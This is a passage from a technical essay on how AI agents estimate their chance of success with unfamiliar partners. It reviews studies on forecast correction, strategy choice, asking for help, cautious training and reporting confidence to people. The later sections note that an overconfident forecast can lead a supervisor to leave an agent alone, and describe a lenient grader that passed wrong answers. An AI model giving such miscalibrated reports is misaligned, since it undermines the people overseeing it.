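For the customer-service agent, U is 90%, and the main assumption is that the customer answers the question just asked. A checker could score this assumption as the share of recent customer messages that meet it. For real customers, the score is 0.98. One deviation makes the conversation fail, so η is 0.98^20, or about 2/3, and the corrected forecast is 0.90 × 2/3 = 0.60. The next table shows how quickly the forecast falls as the score drops.

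| Score for the assumption | η | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 74% |
| 0.98 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 11% |

The developer has to learn η from results instead of guessing it, because a score of 0.98 looks harmless but isn't. The score also has to be precise, since an error of 0.01 shifts the forecast by 11 to 14 points. Measuring it that precisely takes about 750 messages, or 38 full conversations, so the developer has to pool the scores across customers.

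At each moment in a training run, Cao, Gautam and colleagues recorded the scores and calculated η, the time the robot went on to take divided by the time its plan had allowed. In a new run, the robot finds the past moments with the most similar scores and uses their ratios to predict η. Suppose it has 100 seconds left and its plan needs 40. It will finish in time if η is 2.5 or less. If six of the ten most similar moments had a ratio that low, and all ten count equally, the robot forecasts a 60% chance of finishing in time.

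This correction only works if the training runs include broken assumptions. The researchers therefore added noise and distortion to the simulated robot's camera, changed its speed and made it drift to one side. They ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, using two mazes for training and two for testing. For customer service, the equivalent is to write test customers who ignore 1%, 2% or 10% of the agent's questions and record how often the agent succeeds with each. If the worst training customers score 0.99, a method that averages similar past cases can't forecast a success rate much below 74%, even for a customer who ignores every question.

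The checker doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly marks one good reply in a hundred as a deviation, it will do so in training as well, and η will account for it. But its mistakes are a problem if they depend on the partner. A checker that misreads one dialect more often than others would lower the forecast for customers who speak it, even if they are no harder to serve.

### Choosing a strategy by its forecast

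An agent with several strategies can make a corrected forecast for each and follow the strategy with the highest forecast. Pedersen and Crandall tested this in *AlegAATr the Bandit* (2023), using games that two players repeat for many rounds. Their program, AlegAATr, has six strategies, each with its own assumptions about the other player.

| Strategy | What it does | What it assumes about the partner |
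|---|---|---|
| CFR | Plays an equilibrium of the single-round game | Maximizes its own payoff in the current round |
| Maxmin | Secures the best worst-case payoff | Tries to make the agent's payoff as low as possible |
| Coop | Always plays its part in a cooperative solution | Wants to cooperate and won't exploit cooperation |
| Coop-Punish | Cooperates, but punishes a partner who gains by deviating | Is willing to cooperate and will return to it after punishment |
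| Bullied | Accepts the solution that most favours the partner | Insists on that solution but does no further harm |
| Bully-Punish | Demands the solution that most favours itself, and punishes refusal | Will give in, if necessary after punishment |

Nineteen checkers score these assumptions and the progress of each strategy. One tracks whether the partner cooperates when the agent plays Coop. Its score starts at 1, and after each such round it becomes 0.7 times its old value, plus 0.3 if the partner cooperated. Recent behaviour therefore counts most, and the score recovers quickly when a partner starts cooperating. After ten refusals it is down to 0.03, but one cooperative move raises it to 0.32 and a second to 0.52.

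Pedersen and Crandall illustrate this with a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 60 points if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 100 and the other earns nothing. AlegAATr's partner defected for the first ten rounds, and AlegAATr's forecasts for all six strategies fell. AlegAATr mostly defected too, but cooperated occasionally, which gave the partner a chance to respond. In round 11 the partner switched to Coop-Punish. AlegAATr's forecasts for Coop and Coop-Punish rose immediately, and they cooperated for much of the rest of the game.

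When AlegAATr played a copy of itself, its forecasts led it into a mistake. Several rounds of cooperation raised its forecast for Bully-Punish, as if a partner that cooperates would also give in to demands. AlegAATr tried this strategy around round 6, the copy retaliated, and the forecast for Coop-Punish became the highest again. The early scores were consistent with both a partner that would give in and one that would retaliate, and AlegAATr could only find out which it faced by trying to exploit it.

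The main experiment compared AlegAATr with three other programs, BBL, EEE and S++, over three games, with 60 trials for each pairing. BBL estimates which known strategy its partner is using and plays the best reply. EEE mostly repeats whatever has earned it the most. S++ had come first among 25 programs in an earlier comparison. AlegAATr earned significantly more than each of them over the three games combined.

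AlegAATr's advantage was less clear with partners from outside its training. Pedersen and Crandall built a simpler version with six checkers and ran 500 simulations per pairing in five games. With partners from its training set, it earned slightly more than BBL and much more than EEE and S++. With four new partners, it still beat EEE and S++ but did no better than BBL. Three of the four only mixed cooperation and bullying, which AlegAATr had met in training, and the fourth played at random. In a study with 33 people, AlegAATr earned significantly more than EEE but not more than BBL or S++.

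These results measure payoffs, and Pedersen and Crandall don't report how far the forecasts were from what each strategy then earned. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the forecasts rank strategies usefully but weak evidence that they are calibrated, since an agent can choose the best strategy even if all its forecasts are 30 points too high.

### Unknown teammates and a silent bystander

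Pedersen and Crandall also tried AlegAATr in ad hoc teamwork, with four predators that must surround a prey on a grid. AlegAATr controlled one predator and could choose among three strategies. Greedy moves the predator toward the nearest square beside the prey, and Greedy Probabilistic does the same but chooses the direction partly at random. Team Aware assigns each predator a square and plans a path around the others. Two of the five checkers measure whether the teammates move as Greedy or Team Aware would. The others measure how far the team is from the prey, whether it is getting closer, and how often predators seem to block each other.

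AlegAATr played with teammates that all used the same method and with mixed teams. Some teammates used methods it had not met in training. It took about as many moves as the best three of the seven methods tested and significantly fewer than the other four. But Team Aware was one of the best three, so always using Team Aware would have worked equally well. In mixed teams, AlegAATr took slightly more moves than Team Aware on the smallest grid and slightly fewer on the two larger ones, although the error bars overlap. The forecasts helped AlegAATr find a good strategy without knowing beforehand which strategy was good.

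The third experiment shows more clearly how an agent can use a forecast about a partner. A simulated robot had to arrange blocks on a table and could ask a simulated bystander to do the whole job or to fix particular problems. The robot didn't know whether the bystander would help. With an unresponsive bystander, it first asked for the whole job, because that request had the highest forecast. After 15 seconds without a response, that forecast had dropped, so the robot asked for help with particular problems for another 20 seconds. It then did the work itself and finished in just over 150 seconds.

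Twelve people controlled the same robot and mostly had it do the work alone. They were slightly faster than AlegAATr when the bystander ignored requests, though the difference wasn't significant, and much slower when the bystander did whatever the robot asked. AlegAATr had been trained with unresponsive, helpful and even malicious bystanders. Only the bystander's speed was new, and AlegAATr's list of assumptions already included the right one.

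### Assumptions missing from the list

If the list leaves out an assumption, such as that the customer is patient, no score changes directly when the assumption fails. Cao, Gautam and colleagues therefore add progress checkers, which measure something general, such as the distance covered so far. In customer service, one could count the messages the agent needs to complete each part of a request. A progress checker can detect an unforeseen problem, but only after the problem has slowed the work.

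Israelsen and colleagues doubt that listing assumptions is practical for complex agents. The number of assumptions can be "staggeringly large", and the programs that check them could need more resources to run than the agent. Designers also can't know beforehand which assumptions will matter. The objection is weaker if the developer needs to monitor only a few assumptions about the partner, but the developer still can't guarantee that the list is complete.

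The agent can measure how far its current scores are from anything in its training data. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich used this distance, the first model's forecast of success or failure, and two measures of progress as inputs to a second model, which predicts whether that forecast will prove right. The second model had an AUROC of 0.948 on the block task, but this can't be compared directly with the first model's 0.774 because the two models predict different things. Distance alone gave an AUROC of only 0.634. Removing it from the full model lowered the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.912, so it adds something to the other inputs. The agent still can't use distance to detect a partner who is unusual only in ways that no checker measures.

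Writing checkers by hand also takes time. In *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning* (2025), Pedersen and Crandall trained a neural network to produce the scores instead. The network receives written descriptions of the strategy and the environment, and a list of numbers describing the current situation. They trained it on scores from handmade checkers in other environments.

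The network was trained on one complex social game, then tested in five new environments. In four of them, an agent using the network's scores earned about as much as one using handmade checkers. The differences weren't statistically significant, and some of the results varied widely. In the fifth, a repeated game of chicken, the agent with handmade checkers lost 14 points on average, while the agent with the network's scores lost 45. Players do best in this game by taking turns giving way, a pattern the network's scores didn't capture well. Adding chicken to the network's training reduced the loss to about 30 points, which was still clearly worse than with handmade checkers.

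The network removes some of the work, but a developer still has to run each strategy in the new environment, with a variety of partners, to learn how the scores affect its results. The scores are also harder to interpret, because nobody has defined what each one measures. If a forecast drops from 90% to 60%, a handmade checker can show that customers are ignoring questions, while an automatic score may show only that something has changed.

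### Five factors instead of a list

Israelsen and colleagues split an agent's confidence into five factors, an approach they call Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. The table shows how these factors apply to the customer-service agent when it starts work with real customers.

| Factor | Question | With real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Has the agent correctly translated the user's aims into a task? | High, because the company's rules haven't changed |
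| Model and data validity | Does the world behave as the agent's model predicts? | Falls when customers ignore questions |
| Solver quality | Does the agent plan well enough, given its model? | High, because its planning suits the model |
| Expected outcome | How likely are acceptable results, given the model and plan? | Still 90%, because the model describes test customers |
| Past experience | What do earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest? | Low, because it has no record with real customers |

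The factors show where the problem lies, which a single number would hide, but they don't yet provide a corrected forecast. Israelsen and colleagues leave open how to combine the factors, and they work out detailed calculations only for solver quality and expected outcome. Both stay high in the example because they assume the agent's model is correct. Model validity and past experience, the two factors that would signal an unfamiliar partner, are among the three that still lack a detailed method.

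The two approaches could be combined. A checker for the customer's replies is in effect a narrow measure of model validity, and η converts that measure into a change in the expected outcome.

### Training the agent to forecast

The methods so far correct a forecast from outside. Hathidara instead trained the household-task agent itself to give better forecasts at each step. The agent attempts each task six times, and the result of an attempt becomes the correct answer for all its steps. The reward for each step is

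r = w₁ × [1 − (c − Y)²] + w₂ × 4c(1 − c) + w₃ × e

where c is the forecast, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and e is 1 if the agent gave its forecast in the required format. The first term is 1 minus the squared error in the Brier score, so by itself it rewards honesty. The middle term is highest at 50% and discourages forecasts of exactly 0 or 100%. In the basic version, the weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.2. Training also rewards success itself, and compares each attempt with the average of the six.

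The middle term biases the forecast. If the true probability is p, the forecast with the highest expected reward is (p + 0.2) / 1.4 instead of p. An agent with a 5.7% chance of success would therefore do best to forecast 18%. In the experiment, 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the two versions of the reward with this term ended with an ECE of about 0.11. Two other versions replaced the term with one that rewards forecasts for differing from the group's average, and their ECE was about 0.05.

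All four versions had a much lower ECE than the untrained agent's 0.42, but the agent's success rate did not clearly change. Much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare, as the average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always forecasting 5.7% would have scored 0.054.

The agent did learn more than the average, as its AUROC scores for the first three steps show.

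| Comparison | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within tasks | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Pooled, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |

The trained agent is better at recognizing from the start which tasks it will fail, but it is not clearly better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara's explanation is that when all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers the forecast for that task at every step, including the first. There is then no successful attempt to compare with the failures. In a second environment, a set of text adventure games, the agent got better at distinguishing attempts during the opening steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempts.

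The forecasts became more useful for choosing where to rely on the agent. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Hathidara trained each version only once, so the differences between versions may be partly due to chance.

### A reward that doesn't pay for failure

Rewarding accurate forecasts can weaken an agent's incentive to succeed. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, first tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the forecast. If the forecast is 0%, correct and wrong answers both earn 0. A small model trained this way to answer questions with a search tool had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.09 on one test set, but it answered 22% of questions correctly, compared with 43% for the same model trained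 only to answer correctly.

Their solution keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − c)²]
- wrong answer: −β₂ × c²

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the forecast. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the best forecast is still the true probability. With this reward, the model answered 46% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.30, compared with 0.53 after training only for correct answers. On a different set of questions, its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Temperature scaling, with T set to 1.5 instead of fitted to the data, reduced it only to 0.58.

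The study also found that a tool's effect on confidence depends on the feedback it gives. Xuan and colleagues measured the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, with and without tools. Training with a search tool raised this average from 0.86 to 0.97 on one set of questions, while training with a tool that runs code lowered it from 0.97 to 0.89 on a set of maths problems. They suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. A polite customer who never objects may have a similar effect to a search tool, though the study didn't test this.

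Neither training study varied the agent's partner, though Xuan and colleagues varied the tools and the source of the search results. The calibration gains carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search, which is encouraging. But this doesn't show that they would carry over to an unfamiliar partner, who might lose patience or misunderstand a question.

To apply Hathidara's method to partners, a developer could give the agent the same request six times, each time with a different simulated customer. Differences in the results would then come from the customers and from chance, and the agent could learn to adjust its forecast to what a customer writes. If all six attempts used the same customer, the agent might learn only which requests are hard.

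## Deciding what to do with the doubt

An agent that doubts it will succeed has several options besides carrying on or giving up. The table shows what each would mean for the customer-service agent.

| Option | What the agent does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Works as usual | Fails more often with unfamiliar customers |
| Check | Compares what the customer wrote with the records | Takes time and may not affect the decision |
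| Ask | Requests a missing detail | Works only if the customer answers |
| Be cautious | Confirms every step before changing a record | Does worse with familiar customers |
| Hand over | Passes the customer to a person | Uses the person's time |
| Report the doubt | Gives its forecast to a supervisor or another agent | Misleads them if the forecast is wrong |

### A threshold for acting

Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1 point. Handing over is worth 0.5, because the customer gets help but the company pays for it. If the agent's chance of success is p, carrying on is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. This is more than 0.5 only if p is above 75%.

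In the running example, the agent forecasts a 90% chance of success with real customers but succeeds with only 60% of them. It therefore expects to earn an average of 0.8 points per conversation by carrying on, but it earns 0.2. Handing over every customer would have earned 0.5, so the wrong forecast leaves the agent 0.3 points worse off per conversation.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If a success gains G, a failure costs L and help is worth h, the agent should carry on only when

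p > (h + L) / (G + L).

If the agent loses 5 points for a failure, perhaps because it might refund the wrong person, the threshold rises to 92%. The agent should then hand over even the test customers, for whom its 90% forecast is correct.

An agent loses points through a forecast error only if the error puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. With the original stakes, an agent that forecasts 90% when the truth is 80% is overconfident but still right to carry on. An agent that forecasts 76% when the truth is 74% wrongly carries on, but loses only 0.02 points per conversation. A developer who knows the stakes should therefore measure the points lost as well as the Brier score.

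### Checks that cannot change the decision

A check is worth running only if its result might change what the agent does. Suppose the agent succeeds with 90% of one half of its customers and 30% of the other half, but can't tell them apart. It forecasts 60% for everyone, so it hands them all over and earns 0.5 points per customer. If a check revealed which half a customer belonged to, the agent could keep the easy customers, earning 0.8 from each, and hand over the rest, for an average of 0.65. The check is therefore worth up to 0.15 points per customer.

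Now suppose the success rates are 70% and 50%. The forecast is still 60%, but the agent should hand over both kinds of customer, so the check is useless. To decide whether to check, an agent needs to know both the forecast and how much the check might change it.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, the benchmark in which models decide whether to delegate jobs to an imperfect partner, tests this kind of decision. It has 324 scenarios in 23 categories, such as resolving conflicting advice and allocating review time. A model makes three decisions in each scenario, and the instructions give all the probabilities and costs. The researchers can therefore calculate the best policy by working backwards from the last decision:

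cost of an action = expected cost now + expected cost of the best decisions afterwards

A decision is correct if no other action has a lower expected loss, so bad luck doesn't count against a model. The table shows how often each model got all three decisions in a scenario right, and how it did on two kinds of decision about gathering information.

| Model | All three decisions right | Unnecessary tests bought, out of 32 | Chose to learn through work, out of 15 |
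|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

The share of scenarios with no mistakes is a strict measure, because a single wrong decision fails the whole scenario. Even Qwen, which came last, made the right choice in about 81% of its decisions. Some mistakes also had nothing to do with judgment. If the scoring program couldn't read an answer, the answer counted as wrong and the scenario ended. This happened in at least 41 of the roughly 72 scenarios DeepSeek failed.

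The tests in the third column come from scenarios with two contributors, one of whom might later be replaced. Before work began, the model could pay to test either of them. Not testing was best in 32 of these scenarios, but the seven models bought 108 tests in them. Of those tests, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. Others helped, but by less than their price. One test cost 0.30 and reduced later costs by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it.

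Some models also missed cheaper ways to learn. In one scenario, two advisers each recommend a shipping route, and the model can reserve one or both. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.84 compared with 1.86), but the model then learns only whether at least one route worked. Reserving one shows whether the adviser who recommended it was right, which lowers the total expected cost over three decisions from 9.28 to 8.68. Claude Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving in 14 of 15 scenarios like this. When seven matched scenarios offered the same information as an explicit audit, it bought the audit every time. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent willing to pay for tests will also learn from its ordinary work.

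An agent can also react to evidence in the right direction and still make the wrong choice. In a scenario about contracts, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet bought the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they paid for too much protection in both cases.

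### Giving the model the right probabilities

If models made these mistakes because they misjudged their partners, giving the models correct probabilities should fix the mistakes. The researchers tested this on 24 scenarios by adding the exact probability of each possible state of the partner to every request. They then compared decisions with and without these probabilities, using only cases where the model had seen the same events and given a valid answer both times.

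Across the seven models, 18 of 396 decisions changed from wrong to right and 10 changed from right to wrong. Haiku corrected six mistakes and made five new ones. Qwen had the largest apparent gain, completing 20 of 24 scenarios without a mistake, up from 12. Most of that gain came from giving more readable answers, since only two of its valid decisions improved.

The net gain may have been small because most decisions were already right and the models could have worked out the probabilities from the rules. An agent with a real customer has no such rules, so accurate probabilities could help it more. Each model also attempted each scenario only once, so some of the new mistakes may be due to chance.

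The result does show that a good estimate doesn't ensure a good decision. The added text gave the probabilities but not the value of each action, which the model still had to calculate. An agent that correctly estimates its chance of success at 60% and carries on anyway loses the same 0.3 points as one that carries on because it estimates the chance at 90%. When the stakes are known, the developer can have ordinary code compare the estimate with the threshold instead of leaving this to the model.

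### Asking the user

An agent can't tell from a low forecast alone whether to ask a question. The task may be hard, in which case the customer can't help, or the customer may have left something out. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the agent rate both its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty rating runs from 0 if there is only one correct interpretation to 1 if critical details are missing. The agent's instructions are to ask for clarification if this rating is 0.5 or more.

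To test the method, the study removed details from half of the tasks in two benchmarks. A shopping request might omit the colour, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and continued. The table compares this method with asking the agent for a single confidence score, averaged over five models. It also shows the result when the agent always asks for clarification.

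| Measure | Single score | Two numbers | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: F1 for spotting incomplete requests | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Shopping: right about whether to ask | 32% | 49% | 50% |
| Shopping: tasks completed | 10% | 10% | – |
| Household: F1 for spotting incomplete requests | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Household: right about whether to ask | 58% | 68% | 50% |
| Household: tasks completed | 41% | 37% | – |

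Separating the two kinds of uncertainty clearly helped the agents recognize incomplete requests, with a reported 73% improvement in F1 on the household tasks. But half the requests were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67. Only the household agents beat that score, and the shopping agents did no better than a coin toss. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests, and three-quarters of GPT-OSS-120B's questions were about complete ones.

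Better questions also didn't lead to more completed tasks. The average completion rate on the household tasks fell mainly because DeepSeek-v3.2-exp went from completing 54% of them to 23%, even though it asked questions about 93% of the incomplete requests. The study's explanation for such losses is that the agent focuses its reasoning on whether the request is complete and reasons too little about the task.

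The 0.5 threshold works differently for different models. On the household tasks, raising it to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%, but improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88. Developers should choose the threshold separately for each model, weighing the burden of asking a question against the value of the answer.

The simulated user in these tests always gave a complete answer. The real customers in the running example sometimes don't, so an extra question is another chance for the conversation to go wrong. The agent should ask only if the missing detail is worth that risk, or if it has learned to recover from an unexpected reply.

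### Asking with a statistical guarantee

A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may see a plastic bowl and a metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should ask a person for help. A language model lists possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. The method discards the unlikely options. If one remains, the robot acts on it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

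The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to decide which options to keep. Suppose a developer wants the robot to succeed at least 90% of the time and has 99 calibration cases with known correct answers. The developer takes the probability that the model gave to the correct option in each case and ranks these from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 20%, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. If the plastic bowl is at 55% and the metal one at 30%, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If they are at 85% and 10%, it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts without asking.

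The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same source as the calibration cases. The probability assigned to its correct option is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Ninety of those places are at or above the cutoff, so the robot keeps the correct option at least 90% of the time. If the person always chooses correctly when asked, the robot can fail only when it has discarded the correct option.

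This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the robot may have to ask for help more often. In tasks with several steps, the steps affect one another, so Ren and colleagues rank whole tasks by the lowest probability the model gives to a correct step. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

The argument fails if an unfamiliar partner changes where the new case is likely to fall in the ranking. Suppose new users describe objects differently, so that the correct option falls below 20% in four cases out of ten instead of one. The robot then discards the correct option 40% of the time, so its success rate is 60% rather than the guaranteed 90%. The calculation doesn't reveal the change, because the cutoff still comes from the old users. A developer can restore the guarantee by calibrating again with cases from the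 new users, but those cases must represent the users the robot will meet next.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If four-fifths of the users are familiar and the robot succeeds with 95% of them, it can succeed with only 70% of the rest and still meet its 90% target. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of a second partner, the person who answers the robot's questions. If the robot asks in half of its cases and the person answers wrongly in a tenth of those, its success rate can fall by up to five percentage points.

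### Passing the doubt to another agent

When agents work in sequence, one agent's doubt can help the next decide what to check. Fan and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents based on the model Qwen3-8B. In one setup, the first agent answered part of a question using one search, and the second completed the answer using up to two more searches. In another, the first agent solved a maths problem, and the second reviewed the solution.

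Training rewards each agent for correct answers and for stating a probability close to the outcome. The second agent gets extra training on the parts of its output that change most when the first agent's probability is hidden. This encourages the second agent to use that probability.

The table shows how often the final answer was correct. The first three rows use the same trained pair and differ only in which probability the second agent receives.

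| What the second agent receives | Search questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent's probability | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| A note that no probability is available | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| A random probability | 49.3% | 73.1% |
| No probability, in a pair trained without them | 47.5% | 72.9% |

On the search questions, two agents trained without probabilities did worse than a single trained agent, which answered 50.5% correctly. Adding the probability made working together worthwhile. When the first agent was less confident, the second searched more and, in reviews, revised more answers. Hiding the probability made little difference in maths, probably because the reviewer could check the solution directly.

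In maths, random probabilities did more harm than leaving probabilities out, which is good evidence that a misleading forecast can be worse than none. Fan and colleagues also base this conclusion on a test in which they removed one part of the calibration training. That evidence is weaker because they removed it only for the second agent, so the first agent's probabilities could still have been well calibrated.

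The final probability can also be used to choose which answers to check again. Sending back the 20% of answers with the lowest probabilities for another round of searching raised accuracy by 0.74 percentage points, while sending back a random 20% lowered it by 0.17 points. Even among the low-probability answers, the extra round corrected few.

The second agent trained on the first one's reports, so it might trust an unfamiliar agent too much, such as one that reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. It could keep a record of each sender's forecasts and results and use it to correct later forecasts. This takes time, because after ten reports the estimate of a 60% success rate still has a margin of error of about 30 points.

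### Cautious strategies

An agent can also switch to a strategy that depends less on its partner. Suppose the customer-service agent would succeed with 80% of both test and real customers if it confirmed every detail before acting. With the original stakes, this cautious strategy earns 0.6 points per conversation, while the usual strategy earns 0.8 with customers like those in the test and 0.2 with real ones. The cautious strategy is therefore better if the chance that a customer is unfamiliar is above one-third, so the agent doesn't have to be sure before it switches.

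Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train an agent to do as well as possible with its worst partners. They treat training as a game against an adversary, which chooses how often each training partner appears. The adversary favours the partners with whom the agent scores lowest, and the agent then learns to do better with them:

maximize over policies: the lowest average score that any mix of partners can produce

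The adversary would always choose a partner who makes success impossible, and the agent would learn nothing. A second version therefore uses regret, the difference between the agent's score and the best possible score with a given partner. Regret is zero when success is impossible, so the adversary doesn't choose such partners.

The table shows results for a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 4 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone earns 5, and the other earns nothing. The agents trained with nine partners, and the new partners were 512 random variations on those nine.

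| Training aim | Average, familiar partners | Worst score, familiar partners | Largest regret, familiar partners | Average, new partners | Worst score, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average over an equal mix | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 |
| Best worst-case score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 |

An agent can earn at most three points from a partner who always defects, so the agent trained on the worst-case score can't improve on that. But with familiar partners it earns 0.85 points less than it could have on average, and 9 points less with one of them. The adversary had kept pairing it with a partner who always defects, so it never learned how to respond to cooperation. The agent trained on regret gives up much less with familiar partners, but it protects less against the worst partner.

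Villin and colleagues also tried the method in a cooking game, where training on the worst-case score raised the average with familiar partners from 210 to 267 and the worst score from 97 to 225. Caution alone can't explain the higher average, because a perfectly trained agent that aims for the best average would have the highest average by definition. The researchers suggest that the changing mix of partners worked like a course of lessons and helped the agent learn faster.

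With new partners in the same game, the cautious agent's worst score was only 66, though that still beat the 34 from training with an equal mix. As with KnowNo, the protection depends on new partners resembling old ones. The method guarantees a worst-case score only for partners in the training set. Villin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for partners who behave much like those, but it subtracts an allowance for differences that grows with the square of the number of steps. In their three-round Prisoner's Dilemma the allowance is 11.25 points, which reduces a guarantee of 3 points to −8.25. That guarantee is useless because no score in the game can be negative.

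A risk-averse agent gives bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe a standard way to calculate this:

risk-adjusted value = −(1/a) × log(average of exp(−a × payoff))

When a is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As a increases, it approaches the worst outcome. In their version of the Stag Hunt, a hare is worth 2 points, and a stag is worth 4 if the partner also hunts it and nothing otherwise. An agent that maximizes its average score hunts the stag if the partner is more than 50% likely to join in. With a set to 1, the agent needs to be 88% sure. With a familiar partner who joins in 85% of the time, it would choose the hare and give up 1.4 points per hunt on average.

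When Gonzales and colleagues trained agents together, the most risk-averse pairs settled on hunting hares and earned about 20 points per game, while less risk-averse pairs hunted stags and earned about 60. When the researchers made the partner sometimes ignore its training and repeat a fixed action, the risk-averse agents kept a much larger share of their score. But an agent that keeps all of 20 points still earns less than one that keeps 40% of 60, or 24. Developers should therefore compare the agents' scores as well as the share each agent keeps.

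The evidence for risk aversion was stronger in a version of Overcooked. Moderately risk-averse agents did about as well with their training partners as agents that were not risk-averse. When the partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, the moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their score, while the others kept less than 40%.

The researchers also paired agents that had trained with different methods, and the risk-averse agent usually earned at least as much as its partner. This is weaker evidence, because earning more than a partner doesn't show that the pair did well. A better comparison would give the same partner to a risk-averse agent and to an ordinary one.

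### Telling a person

A person who receives an agent's forecast still has to decide how much to rely on it. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, studied this with 155 people who each guided a simulated robot across a map. The person could switch between steering the robot and letting it drive itself at any time, or abandon the task. Craters ended the task, and debris sent the self-driving robot off course. The person could see only the area near the robot and the places it had already explored.

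The robot reported its confidence before some of each person's tasks but not others, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The reports were based on 100 simulations of the task for one group and were random for another. Each task was worth 5 points towards a bonus, minus 5 if it failed, 3 if the person abandoned it, or 0.1 for each move the person made by hand. Someone choosing between letting the robot drive and abandoning the task should therefore have let it drive if its chance of success was above 40%.

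Teams that received the simulation-based reports failed significantly less often than teams without reports. They also abandoned more tasks, so not every avoided failure became a success. People steered more themselves when the robot reported low confidence than when it reported high confidence.

Participants' stated trust in the robot was only slightly higher with the simulation-based reports, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. How well the robot drove had a large effect on stated trust. The reports mostly affected what people did, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of their effect. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the questions may have led people to rate the robot's driving rather than its ability to assess itself.

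People also tended to follow random reports. So an agent that forecasts a 90% success rate with unfamiliar customers may persuade a supervisor to leave it alone when it most needs help. The supervisor could judge the forecast better if the agent also reported its basis, such as "90%, from 1,000 test conversations and none with real customers".

A forecast made before the task can also go out of date. Conlon and colleagues warn that in longer or more complex tasks, an old forecast could lead people to push a robot beyond its abilities. In the running example, if a supervisor still sees the opening forecast of 90% after an unexpected reply, they have no reason to step in.

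## Checking a claim that an agent knows its limits

Suppose a company claims that its customer-service agent knows its limits with unfamiliar customers. It reports 200 test conversations, ten with each of 20 new customers. The agent forecast a 62% chance of success on average and succeeded 60% of the time, and its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.70. A buyer can check the claim in five steps. The company can answer the first questions from its test plan, but the last one needs a new test.

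### What the agent forecast

The buyer first needs to know what counted as a success, whether the forecast covered the whole conversation, and when the agent made the forecast. An AUROC of 0.70 would be respectable for forecasts made before the first message but poor for forecasts made after the last one.

The choice of grader can change the result completely. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) scored the same attempts with two graders. The agents used simulated tools for jobs such as checking the weather and managing a calendar. One grader accepted any answer that shared a few words with a stored reference. Some references were only descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an answer could pass by naming the city even if it gave the wrong temperature. The other grader was a program that checked which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave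 them, and whether its answer matched what they returned.

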